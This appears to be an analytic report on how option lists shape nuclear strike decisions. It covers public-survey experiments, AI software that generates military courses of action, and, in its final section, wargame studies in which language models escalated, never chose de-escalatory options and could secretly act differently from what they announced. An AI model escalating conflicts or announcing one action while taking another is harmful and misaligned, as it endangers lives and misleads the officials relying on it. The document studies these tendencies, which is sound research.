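Many of the nuclear experiments use a story that Sagan and Valentino (2017) devised in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* to recreate Truman's choice in 1945. In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans a mock news report in which Iran had attacked a US warship and Congress had declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran and lose about 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. The bomb described varied between respondents.

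| Air strike | Preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | 48% |
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% |

The first and last figures come from Sagan and Valentino's summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, and the middle one comes from Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. Changing the weapon moved support by 11 points, while a 20-fold increase in civilian deaths moved it by only 8 points.

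The wording of the question mattered about as much. When Sagan and Valentino asked whether people would support a president who had already decided on the nuclear strike, about 59 per cent said yes, whichever death toll they had read. Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) quotes Sagan as saying that 60 per cent would approve of killing 2 million Iranians. That figure is for support of a decision already made, since fewer than half preferred such a strike when asked to choose. Likewise, a leader asked by an aide to approve a plan may say yes to one they would not have chosen themselves.

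Sagan and Valentino also changed the list of options. In one version of the survey they added a peace deal that would have ended the war and let Iran's supreme leader keep a spiritual role without political power. Preble (2017) reports in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* that 41.1 per cent chose the deal, while 40.3 per cent still chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000. If everyone else chose the invasion, support for the invasion was about 26 points lower than in the main version, and support for the strike about 15 points lower.

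The story leaves out other things that would come up in a real debate. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who repeated the survey with a colleague, wrote in *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians nope* (2019) that mentioning the Geneva Conventions reversed the result on saturation bombing. She told UMass Amherst that the most neutral wording they could find gave a more accurate picture. Her finding suggests that a line about the law can matter as much as the casualty figures. But it concerns the bombing of cities in general, so it does not show that a legal reminder would turn people against a nuclear strike.

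Putting an unlawful action on a list may also make it look lawful. *Breaking Bad?* (2020) reports that Americans' understanding of the laws of war gets worse when surveys invite them to state a preference about war crimes. If leaders react the same way, the lawyers who remove unlawful strikes before a president sees them also protect the president's understanding of what is lawful.

### How large death tolls lose their weight

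The most detailed version of the Iran experiment is *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Texas National Security Review* in June 2026. The researchers surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024, with roughly equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. In the scenario, the United States is certain to win the ground war, and a nuclear strike would save the soldiers who would otherwise die winning it. The researchers varied the number of soldiers at risk, and told half the respondents that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and the other half 2 million.

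| Expected US deaths in the ground war | Chose the strike killing 100,000 | Chose the strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 21% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 25% |
| 8,000 | 36% | 32% |
| 20,000 | 46% | 36% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 36% |

One version of the story gave no figure for soldiers' deaths and said instead that continuing the war would bring political tension and public opposition. Compared with that version, stating that 100 soldiers would die raised support for a strike by about 7 points. When the stated toll was 1,000 soldiers or fewer, respondents were about as willing to support a strike that would kill 2 million people as one that would kill 100,000.

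The researchers attribute this partly to psychic numbing, the weakening of emotional response as the number of victims grows. In prospect theory, a leading model of decisions under risk, the felt weight of deaths rises steeply for the first deaths and then levels off. If the felt weight of *N* deaths were √*N*, for example, 2 million deaths would feel √20, or about 4.5, times as bad as 100,000, even though 20 times as many people died.

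The same curve predicts that saving 8,000 soldiers should feel more valuable when it brings losses down to zero:

- from 8,000 deaths to none: √8,000 − 0 ≈ 89
- from 20,000 deaths to 12,000: √20,000 − √12,000 ≈ 32

A separate pair of surveys tested this prediction. According to the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, there is a 98 per cent probability that support was higher when the strike cut losses from 8,000 to zero than when it left 12,000 soldiers still to die. Framing is not the only possible explanation, because a respondent may reasonably conclude that a bomb has not done much to end the war if 12,000 more soldiers will die after it falls.

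Respondents may also have ignored the larger toll for a reason other than numbing. Slovic (2023) argues that people simplify hard trade-offs by attending to the aim they can most easily defend, which for a government is national security. On this account, some respondents never weighed the Iranian deaths, so more vivid casualty figures might not change their choice, though a numbed reader might respond to them.

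### Adding a second strike

After making their first choice, respondents learned that the military had revised its plan and was considering two targets in the city. A bomb on one would kill 100,000 civilians and a bomb on the other 2 million. Everyone then chose from the same three options, the two strikes and the ground war. The results below combine all the levels of troop losses in the table above.

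| | First saw the 100,000-death strike | First saw the 2-million-death strike |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,227 | 1,226 |
| Chose a strike when offered one | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose a strike when offered both | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| of which, the smaller | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| of which, the larger | 4.0% | 5.1% |

The first group provides the proper test for a decoy. The larger strike saved no more soldiers than the smaller one and killed 20 times as many civilians, so a decoy effect should have made the smaller strike more popular. Instead, support for the smaller strike fell by 3 points. Only 39 of the 839 people who had chosen the ground war switched to the smaller strike, and 36 people switched the other way. Shifts this small could be people changing their minds at random, because there was no comparison group that answered twice without a new option.

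In the second group, support for using a nuclear weapon rose by 12 points when the researchers added the smaller strike. Of the 888 people who had preferred the ground war, 169 now chose to kill 100,000 civilians, and one called it "kind of like a bargain". *Scientific American* called this a decoy effect, as did three of the study's authors, Post, Slovic and McDermott, in *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War*. The published paper rejects that label because the researchers had added the better strike, not the worse one.

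Some of that 12-point rise involves no bias. A person who would accept 100,000 deaths to save the troops, but not 2 million, should choose the ground war first and the smaller strike later. In the first group, which saw only the smaller strike, 31.6 per cent chose it. If preferences were stable, the second group should have ended near that figure, but it reached 40 per cent.

The remaining 8 points are the best evidence in the study that a list can affect a choice. Both groups ended with the same three options, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The people who had first considered 2 million deaths were more willing to use a nuclear weapon, probably because 100,000 then looked small. The first group may also have held back to stay consistent, since many of its members had already turned the smaller strike down. The phrase "revised bombing plan" could have widened the gap too,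 if the second group took it to mean that officers had worked to make the strike more humane. Under each of these explanations, the order in which people saw the options affected the result.

*The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads* stresses that 37.4 per cent of the second group changed their preference. More than half of those people only swapped the larger bomb for the smaller. If each respondent had been president, the average number of civilians killed by the bomb would have changed as follows:

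| | Offered one strike | Offered both |
|---|---|---|
| First saw the smaller strike | 32,000 | 108,000 |
| First saw the larger strike | 551,000 | 138,000 |

Adding the smaller strike made nuclear use more likely but cut expected deaths by three-quarters, which is close to what supporters of limited options hope for. These figures exclude American deaths and any escalation. Adding the larger strike barely changed how many people used a nuclear weapon, but it more than tripled expected deaths because a few people chose it. Of the 388 people who had picked the smaller strike, 45 switched to the larger one. Many wanted to punish Iran severely, so the extra deaths made the larger strike more attractive to them, and it did not act as a decoy.

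### The killing of Qassem Soleimani

In a case that resembles that last result, US officials reportedly gave Donald Trump an option to make the others look moderate, and he chose it. The *New York Times* published the original account on 4 January 2020, the day after the drone strike, relying on unnamed officials for what the drafters had expected.

Nine days later NBC News reported a different reason why the option was on the list. Current and former officials told it that Trump had authorised killing Soleimani seven months earlier, on condition that Iranian aggression had killed an American and that he gave final approval. An American contractor died in a rocket attack in Iraq on 27 December. If NBC's account is right, the killing was on the list because Trump had already authorised it conditionally, and the list's drafters had little reason to be surprised when he chose it. Both reports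 could also be partly true, since some officers may have included the option under orders while assuming that Trump would not choose it.

Neither report establishes whether the option of killing the commander worked as a decoy. It does not meet the strict definition because, although riskier than the other options, it was not worse in every respect. Killing a commander achieves something that bombing a militia's storehouses does not. At most, the option could have made the militia strikes look like a compromise.

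In the Iran survey, about one in nine of those who had accepted the smaller nuclear strike moved to the most extreme option on their list, as Trump did with his. That share does not show how likely a particular president would be to do so.

### Leaving out "do not launch"

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, tested a simpler change, which was to add an explicit option not to launch. Some respondents had to choose among nuclear strikes with different death tolls, while others also had the option not to launch. Scientific American reports that more people declined to launch when the list included that option, and that many of them would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. The article gives no percentages. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente say in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* that most people chose some form of retaliation when the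 list lacked the option.

Weiner concludes that people under pressure do not think to ask for an option that is missing. That inference depends on whether respondents could refuse every strike on the list. If they had to choose one, the result mainly measures how many people gave an answer they did not want. A president does not have to choose a strike, but may feel pressed to when an officer is waiting on the line for an order.

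She wants every briefing to present not launching as prominently as the strikes, and says there is "no harm" in it. The extra line would take a few seconds to read. But someone who believes deterrence depends on near-certain retaliation might see some harm, because an enemy who learned of the line could become more hopeful that the president would choose not to launch.

### Survey respondents and presidents

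The main objection to all this work is that it surveyed members of the public rather than presidents. Presidents have advisers who can point out a missing option, and they know that history will judge them. In the Iran story, Iran also cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons, which removes the greatest restraint on using them. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a president would order a strike against Russia or China.

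The direction of a list's effect may generalize to leaders better than the percentages do. Joshua Kertzer's 2022 review of experiments on both political elites and ordinary citizens found that the two groups usually responded in similar ways. Few of those experiments involved anything like a strike menu, but they give no reason to assume that experienced people are unaffected by how a list is made up.

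*The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making* (Mintz, Geva and colleagues, 2014; first printed in 1997) is the closest test on officers. Senior US Air Force officers chose a response to an international crisis on a computer that recorded which information they looked at. Some had a fixed list of options, while others received new ones while deciding. This difference significantly affected how they compared the options and which one they chose. The result matters for a crisis lasting days, when staff would keep adding to the menu. But the experiment varied when options arrived and did not test decoys.

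Weiner and her colleague Moritz Kütt more closely recreated the pressure of a launch decision. In late 2021, they had Princeton students and Washington policy professionals take part in *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a simulation hosted by Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. Each participant played the president in virtual reality during an apparent missile attack. IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World* describes a choice of retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people. Riles reports in *Inside the Nuclear Decision* that two-thirds of participants launched, even with warnings that the alarm might be false. To find out how much the list affected these decisions, researchers would need to compare them with the decisions of people given a different list.

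Slovic, McDermott and Post, who used to train nuclear strike advisers at STRATCOM, argue that short deadlines and technical briefings could strengthen comparison effects in a real crisis. Their evidence from a military sample concerns emotion. When asked to imagine a major attack on US forces or territory, 89 per cent of respondents expected to feel high levels of anger and 29 per cent high levels of fear. Earlier research links anger to taking more risks. Slovic, McDermott and Post do not give the sample size, and people often predict their own feelings badly. Simonson's finding about justification also suggests that accountability could make a decoy more effective.

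Averages can also hide large differences between readers. The researchers scored respondents on eight attitudes they considered punitive, such as support for the death penalty and the belief that some people deserve to suffer. When offered the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, about 10 per cent of the least punitive third chose it, compared with 47 per cent of the most punitive third. That gap is three times as large as the biggest change the researchers produced by altering the list. One president might ignore a new option that would lead another to order a strike, and staff who had worked with a president for years would have a fair idea of how that president would react.

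## How software generates and ranks military options

Software that generates military options needs rules about which actions it may combine, which plans it must discard and what counts as a good result. People write these rules well before a crisis, whereas staff who draft options by hand can decide case by case what belongs on the list. The leader may never see the rules.

### From an order to a shortlist

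Most such software follows the steps that staff officers already use. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, propose a way for AI to carry out each one. Park is an officer at South Korea's defence ministry, and the three describe a design, not a system they have built. It would work as follows:

1. A language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the objective, the tasks and the constraints, such as a river across the route.
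2. Other programs combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy. Where nobody has seen a unit that enemy doctrine calls for, an AI model estimates its position, and the map shows the estimate as a dashed line.
3. The system combines the available units, weapons and routes into candidate plans and keeps those the forces could carry out.
4. A simulated battle pits each candidate against the enemy's most likely plan. It gives a chance of success, an expected rate of damage and a measure of how reliable the result is.
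5. The system ranks the candidates on these measures and recommends the best one to the commander, with an explanation of how it reached each prediction.

Park and colleagues think current AI can already generate "all possible CoA [course of action] options" once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. That can only mean all the plans that the designers' list of units and actions allows. The design also leaves out strategy, because strategy involves diplomacy and politics. This is sensible for a battalion taking a hill, but a president's choices are mostly strategic. Somebody would have to add the diplomatic and economic options by hand.

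A plan's score also depends on which enemy reply it faces in the simulated battle. A plan can do well against the most likely reply but lead to disaster against a less likely one, which may be the greater concern in a nuclear crisis. The proposed system would also rate how threatening each possible enemy plan is, so a designer could test candidates against the most dangerous ones too. Park and colleagues suggest training the simulation partly on plans that officers have judged best in tactical discussions, so candidates that resemble what officers already favour would probably score well.

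### A language model that plans attacks

Language models made it much easier to generate candidate options. Goecks and Waytowich tested this approach in *COA-GPT* (2024) at the US Army Research Laboratory, using GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Their test scenario was a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side.

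The researchers gave the model the facts of the mission, short extracts from army doctrine and two commands. One command sent a unit to a point on the map and had it attack any enemy on the way, and the other sent a unit to attack a particular enemy. The model had to give every friendly unit one of these commands. The doctrine extracts mentioned defence and withdrawal, but the model had no command for either. The closest it could come to a defence was to order a unit to attack towards a point near its current position.

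The researchers' scoring of the finished plans also favoured attack. A plan gained ten points for each unit that crossed a bridge and for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed and for each that retreated over a bridge. A plan therefore scored ten points higher if a unit crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed than if that unit stayed safely on the near bank.

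For each version of COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and simulated each one ten times. Without human help, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems. The researchers then gave every plan the same two written corrections. The first sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation, and the second sent the scout alone to one bridge and split most of the other units between two enemy artillery positions. Scores rose, and the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert. COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other systems or the expert, possibly because it gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others could keep giving orders throughout the battle.

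The human corrections also narrowed the spread of scores. Goecks and Waytowich attribute the spread to differences among the plans, because the game involves little chance. If they are right, the corrections made the plans better on average and more alike.

The researchers had instructed the model that each course of action "must differ significantly from the others". But they requested only one plan at a time in the test, so the results do not show how varied COA-GPT's options for a commander would have been. Models have improved greatly since then, and a current one would probably fight the same battle better, but it still could not propose a withdrawal unless somebody added a command for it.

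### Software against Air Force officers

In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with its own personnel in a series of experiments in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The second experiment, in August, concerned plans of attack. According to the Department of War, two vendors' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour and were as accurate as people. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the programs answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without them.

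According to Breaking Defense (2025), Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would work. He said people would have to check them "for the foreseeable future". TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts this caution with the official press release, in which a colonel said the experiment had "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical".

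Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is an average of 300 per problem. In one case, 70 per cent of the software's recommendations were valid, though the organisers said a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of the 300 would be invalid. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours per problem, which would cancel the gain in speed. In practice the officer would check only the top few, so the ranking would determine which plans a person checked.

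In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British operators fought a simulated battle using tools from seven teams, six from industry and one from the Air Force. Human teams typically took about 19 minutes to come up with options, and 48 per cent of those options were viable and tactically valid, according to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were valid.

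That comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and the official account gives no average for the tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) also notes that Air Force training does not usually cover the scenario, so the officers were out of practice. The simulation could not fully include weather, and organisers manually announced effects such as an airfield closure. These limitations are unlikely to explain the whole 49-point gap. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "80% solutions" that gave operators a starting point.

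A valid option is one that could work, even if it barely differs from the next one. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave the example of a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with its own risks and need for tankers, jamming or cyber support. Officers running an air battle need that kind of variety because a route may close at any moment. To a president, all of those plans are the same decision to bomb. SIOP-63's 4,000 courses of action had a similar weakness.

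### How the score decides the list

Suppose an adversary's missile brigade has fired conventional missiles at an ally's port, and a commander asks for responses that would take effect within 48 hours. The figures in this example are invented. The software generates 400 candidates, of which 360 are strikes, because strikes can vary in aircraft, weapon, route and timing, far more than an ultimatum can. A feasibility check removes 175 candidates, including a blockade that would take a week to set up. Six of the remaining 225 will represent the rest.

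| Option | Launchers destroyed | Attacks on the port prevented | Chance of wider war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike, northern route | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Air strike, southern route | 78% | 69% | 20% |
| Missile strike on launchers and headquarters | 75% | 72% | 30% |
| Cyberattack on the brigade's communications | 0% | 45% | 8% |
| Air defences moved to the port | 0% | 55% | 3% |
| Ultimatum and a pause for talks | 0% | 35% | 2% |

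The commander's screen has room for three options. Which three appear depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers destroyed | Air strike, north | Air strike, south | Missile strike |
| Attacks prevented | Missile strike | Air strike, north | Air strike, south |
| Attacks prevented − chance of wider war | Air defences | Air strike, north | Air strike, south |
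| Attacks prevented − 2 × chance of wider war | Air defences | Ultimatum | Air strike, north |
| Attacks prevented, one option of each kind | Missile strike | Air defences | Cyberattack |

The first rule counts only military damage, and all three options are strikes. Two of them are the same strike by different routes, so the commander has only two distinct strikes to choose from. The 1962 blockade of Cuba would have scored poorly under such a rule because it destroyed no missiles.

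The second rule measures the actual purpose, which is to protect the port. It changes the order but still shows only strikes. Non-military options appear when the score also counts the risk of a wider war, and then the weight given to that risk matters a great deal. With a weight of 2, the ultimatum comes second:

35 − (2 × 2) = 31

The northern air strike scores 70 − (2 × 20) = 30. If the weight were 1.8 instead of 2, the ultimatum would no longer appear on the screen. The weight is a political judgement about how much protection for the port is worth giving up to avoid a wider war, but on the screen it would look like part of the arithmetic.

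The last rule keeps the same score but requires the options to be of different kinds. It gives the commander three quite different options, but somebody has to define what counts as a kind. If air strikes and missile strikes count as separate kinds, both appear and displace the cyberattack. A variety rule also works poorly with a bad score. If the score counts only launchers destroyed, every option other than a strike gets zero, and something as arbitrary as the order of entries in a database could determine which of them the commander sees.

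Several different people would usually make these choices:

| Choice | Who would usually make it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Leader or commander | "Destroy the launchers" and "protect the port" call for different scores |
| Permitted actions | Software designers and military advisers | Software with no ultimatum among its actions cannot offer one |
| Feasibility limits | Planning staff | The 48-hour limit removes the blockade |
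| Estimates of the enemy's reaction | Intelligence analysts and modellers | They supply the chance of wider war |
| Score and weights | Analysts and designers | They can fill the list with strikes |
| Number shown and variety rule | Interface designers | Three places, with or without near-copies |

The leader directly makes only the first of the choices that shape the list. In the COA-GPT experiment, two researchers made nearly all of them, which was reasonable for a game. In a real system, different offices and contractors would make them, and perhaps nobody would have reviewed their combined effect.

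### What is known about nuclear planning

Planners at STRATCOM already write strike options with software. Welsh (2014), in *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning*, describes the Mission Planning and Analysis System as the country's comprehensive system for developing executable nuclear plans and options. Some of its programs then dated from the 1980s. In its budget request for 2020, the U.S. Air Force said the system develops both nuclear and conventional attack options, at four levels of planning detail. An upgrade was to improve its analysis of consequences, but neither account mentions AI.

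A second program, the Air Force's NLCC Decision Support System, is closer to the president. It is probably the tool that the IDA study described in 2019 as giving a picture of the situation. Work on it may have begun around 2018, but the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists no money for it in 2018 or 2019 and a request for $9.18 million in 2020. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)*, a summary of the 2026 budget request, gives the tool a larger role, which is to provide "response options" to strategic leaders on a mobile display during fast-moving national emergencies. The software might generate these options or only display ones that planners have prepared. The summary does not mention AI here either.

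STRATCOM's commanders have talked about AI more openly, but in general terms. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton said the command was developing AI-enabled "decision support tools" for leaders. The next month he said he would like to answer a president's request with options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). This is the plainest public sign that STRATCOM wants AI to help it write options faster. But when Cotton explained what he meant, he mentioned processing intelligence and tracking the status of his forces.

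In March 2025, General Anthony J. Cotton told senators that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (Cotton, 2025). He also wrote of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that much of that adoption was still to come.

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, gave a joint interview in June 2026 with General Randall Reed, who runs the military's transport command. They said their staffs were increasingly using AI to plan routes and manage assets. Most of the examples in DefenseScoop's article concern logistics, although its headline, *Combatant commands generating war plans 'faster and sooner' with AI*, suggests broader use. Reed came closest to strike planning when he said that AI-generated transport options let Correll "accelerate the development of options for his scheme of maneuver". On nuclear forces, Correll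 said only that his command would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used and would keep a human in the loop.

Software could also shape a nuclear menu indirectly. A bomber strike may need tankers, and if transport software ranks the necessary flights as too slow, planners might drop the strike before anyone compares it with the other options. This is an inference from Reed's remark, and neither officer described such a case.

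In August 2026 Correll made a stronger claim about AI in general, saying that the first country to make full and responsible use of it in areas including planning and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Like the earlier statements, this leaves open whether AI writes or ranks nuclear strike options.

Outside analysts have filled some of the gap with informed guesses. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) for the Institute for Security and Technology, says that software in command centres already presents options and their consequences to leaders on short timelines. They expect AI to go on to recommend courses of action "within moments" and to keep re-ranking strike options as intelligence changes. They acknowledge that much of the subject is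 secret and that they have "connected the dots".

Some of those connections are weak. One example is a Navy data link whose manufacturer does not mention AI, although Saltini and colleagues think the next version will probably include it. They also cite partnerships between AI companies and the US nuclear weapons laboratories, but the stated purposes are research, nuclear security and risk assessment, not writing strike plans. The evidence is stronger for conventional war. Park and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* report from March 2026 that the US military used Anthropic's language model Claude, through the Maven targeting system, to analyse intelligence and help prioritise targets in Iran.

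### The case for machine-written options

Speed is the most obvious benefit. SIOP-63's five options took about eight months to build, and even a rough estimate for one new strike on Cuba took a night. If software could do such work in minutes, a president could ask for an option that wasn't on the menu and still have time to consider it. Legal review would still take time, so the whole process would speed up less than the drafting.

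Correll warned that adversaries could use AI to "support targeting in ways that compress decision timelines", Breaking Defense reports in *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, Stratcom chief says* (2026). If that left leaders less time to decide, a command that still needed hours to draft a new option would have to use preplanned ones more often.

Software can also rebuild a list under different assumptions. In the port example, a commander could compare all five shortlists within seconds and see how much the result depends on the weight given to a wider war. Human staff rarely have time to produce five versions, and they may not want to, as when the Joint Chiefs resisted the smallest strike on Cuba. Software has no such preference, but its lists will reflect the preferences of whoever sets the score.

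Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, has made the most specific public proposal for using such software in nuclear decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he proposes a model that predicts how an adversary would react to each option, based on profiles of the adversary's leaders, the adversary's aims, the forces on both sides and how much each side has at stake. He rejects letting AI choose targets or courses of action.

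He illustrates the idea with a conventional US attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model might report these chances:

- 68 per cent that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons
- 20 per cent that it does nothing
- 10 per cent that it destroys the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon
- 2 per cent that it strikes Hawaii with one

In a second case, China has already used nuclear weapons and the president has ordered a nuclear strike in response. The commander would submit several versions of the strike, and the model would estimate which was most likely to end the war and which to provoke a full-scale nuclear response. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

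Such a model would supply the estimate of wider war that a score based only on damage leaves out. In the port example, including that estimate brought non-military options onto the list. The model's ranking might also be more reliable than its percentages. If it overstated China's readiness to escalate by the same amount for every option, the order would stay the same, but errors that differed between options could change it. For example, if the model put the risk from both air strikes at 10 per cent instead of 20, the northern air strike would score 50 with a weight of 2 and move from third place to first.

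The menu is narrower in the second case than in the first because the president has already chosen nuclear use, so the model would compare strikes only with one another. The label "least likely to escalate" would mean that a strike was less likely to escalate than the other strikes, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the strike was safe. Adding a conventional reply and a pause to the comparison would be easy and would show how much risk even the best strike carried.

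Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That is hard to test. If the 2 per cent figure for Hawaii were right, the United States would need to carry out about 150 such attacks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one nuclear strike there. Analysts could test a model on past conventional crises, which are more numerous, and compare it with human experts given the same information. A model that did well on those might still be wrong about how leaders behave after the first nuclear explosion. Human experts have the same problem, but the test would at least show whether the model or the experts deserved more trust up to that point.

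## Which options language models choose in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have tested language models, AI systems that produce text in reply to a prompt, in the role of national leaders or their advisers. The tests include a few hundred simulated conflicts and several hundred thousand single questions. In nearly all of them, the researchers wrote the option menu and the model only picked from it. The results are therefore indirect evidence of how models would write menus, but they show which options a model passes over and how much its choices change when someone rewords the question.

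### The first wargames

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024), introduced a design that later studies followed. In each simulation, one model played all eight countries, and each country chose from 27 preset actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, over 14 simulated days. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, ten times each in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

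Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, recount that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained further on human ratings of its answers, escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It adds that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 later models in 2025.

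Elbaum and Panter rebuilt the game with the neutral start and one small model, Mistral-7B, to see what an ordinary user could change. They varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and separately added short instructions to the prompt.

| Change | Fall in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature cut from 1.0 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1.0 to 0.01 | 48% |
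| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to write about balancing goals against unwanted reactions | 28% |
| Instruction to write about de-escalation first | 57% |

The additions to the prompt were meant to be tiny, fewer than 50 words in about 1,800. Before any changes, each country took about 32 actions per game, an average of 0.08 of them nuclear. That is about six nuclear actions across all countries in ten games. The de-escalation instruction reduced this to none.

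Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that the escalation in Rivera's games was not inevitable. But if 50 words in a prompt can halve the escalation score, a different 50 words could presumably raise it, and a busy officer may not know which words the prompt contains. They also tested only one small model, which had little safety training.

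### Payne's crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

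The list had 30 actions. Payne gave each a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Part of the list | Options | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | 8 | Propose a ceasefire, pull back from outposts, surrender |
| Status quo | 1 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| Diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure | 11 | Formal protest, sanctions, full-scale assault |
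| Nuclear threats and first use | 5 | Nuclear test, one tactical strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Several tactical strikes, threat to cities |
| All-out nuclear war | 1 | Attack on the capital and population centres |

No model chose any of the eight de-escalatory options. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 45 of about 650 choices. Models that were losing sometimes reduced the violence, but they never conceded anything. Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

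The game's rules are a third explanation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that proposed a ceasefire would lose territory unless its rival de-escalated as far in the same turn. Games could end in territorial victory, surrender, mutual all-out attack or expiry of the turn limit, but not in an agreement. The models could not see the numbers, but they could see the territorial balance and all earlier moves.

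This explains why models generally avoided the bottom of the list, but it explains less well why they never tried a ceasefire. Suppose the rival launches a full-scale conventional assault, which has a value of 80. Returning to the start line has a value of 0 and proposing a ceasefire −15, so the gaps are 80 and 95. If territorial losses are proportional to those gaps, a model that proposes a ceasefire loses about a fifth more territory than one that returns to the start line. If the rival instead launches a tactical nuclear strike, which has a value of 450, the model loses only 3 per cent more.

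The wording of the options may account for some of the rest. Seven of the eight de-escalatory labels used words such as "surrender", "withdrawal", "pullback" or "concession", while the start-line option sounded neutral. One scenario included a warning to the players that "backing down or appearing weak" would make allies reconsider their commitments. No option resembled the missile trade of 1962, in which each side gave something up. Payne did not test different labels or a different territory rule, so his results cannot separate these possible causes from a tendency in the models.

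#### What the 95 per cent figure means

Reports on the games often quote a figure of 95 per cent, which has two meanings. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for signals and threats. In the paper, Payne gives 95 per cent both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use. The second count includes every action at or above the level of a tactical strike. Two of these actions are threats of a strategic attack, which the list places above battlefield strikes, so a side that made such a threat without firing would still count.

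The counts also include accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear-level action, including signalling, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of games and produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those games and a set of tactical strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into attacks on cities. Payne explains this, but his table still shows GPT-5.2 reaching all-out war in 14 per cent of its games, even though it never chose all-out war.

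Accidents in real crises often make matters worse, as the stray U-2 flight of October 1962 could have. The rule is therefore a fair way to simulate a war, but a bad way to measure which option a model prefers.

#### Deadlines and differences between models

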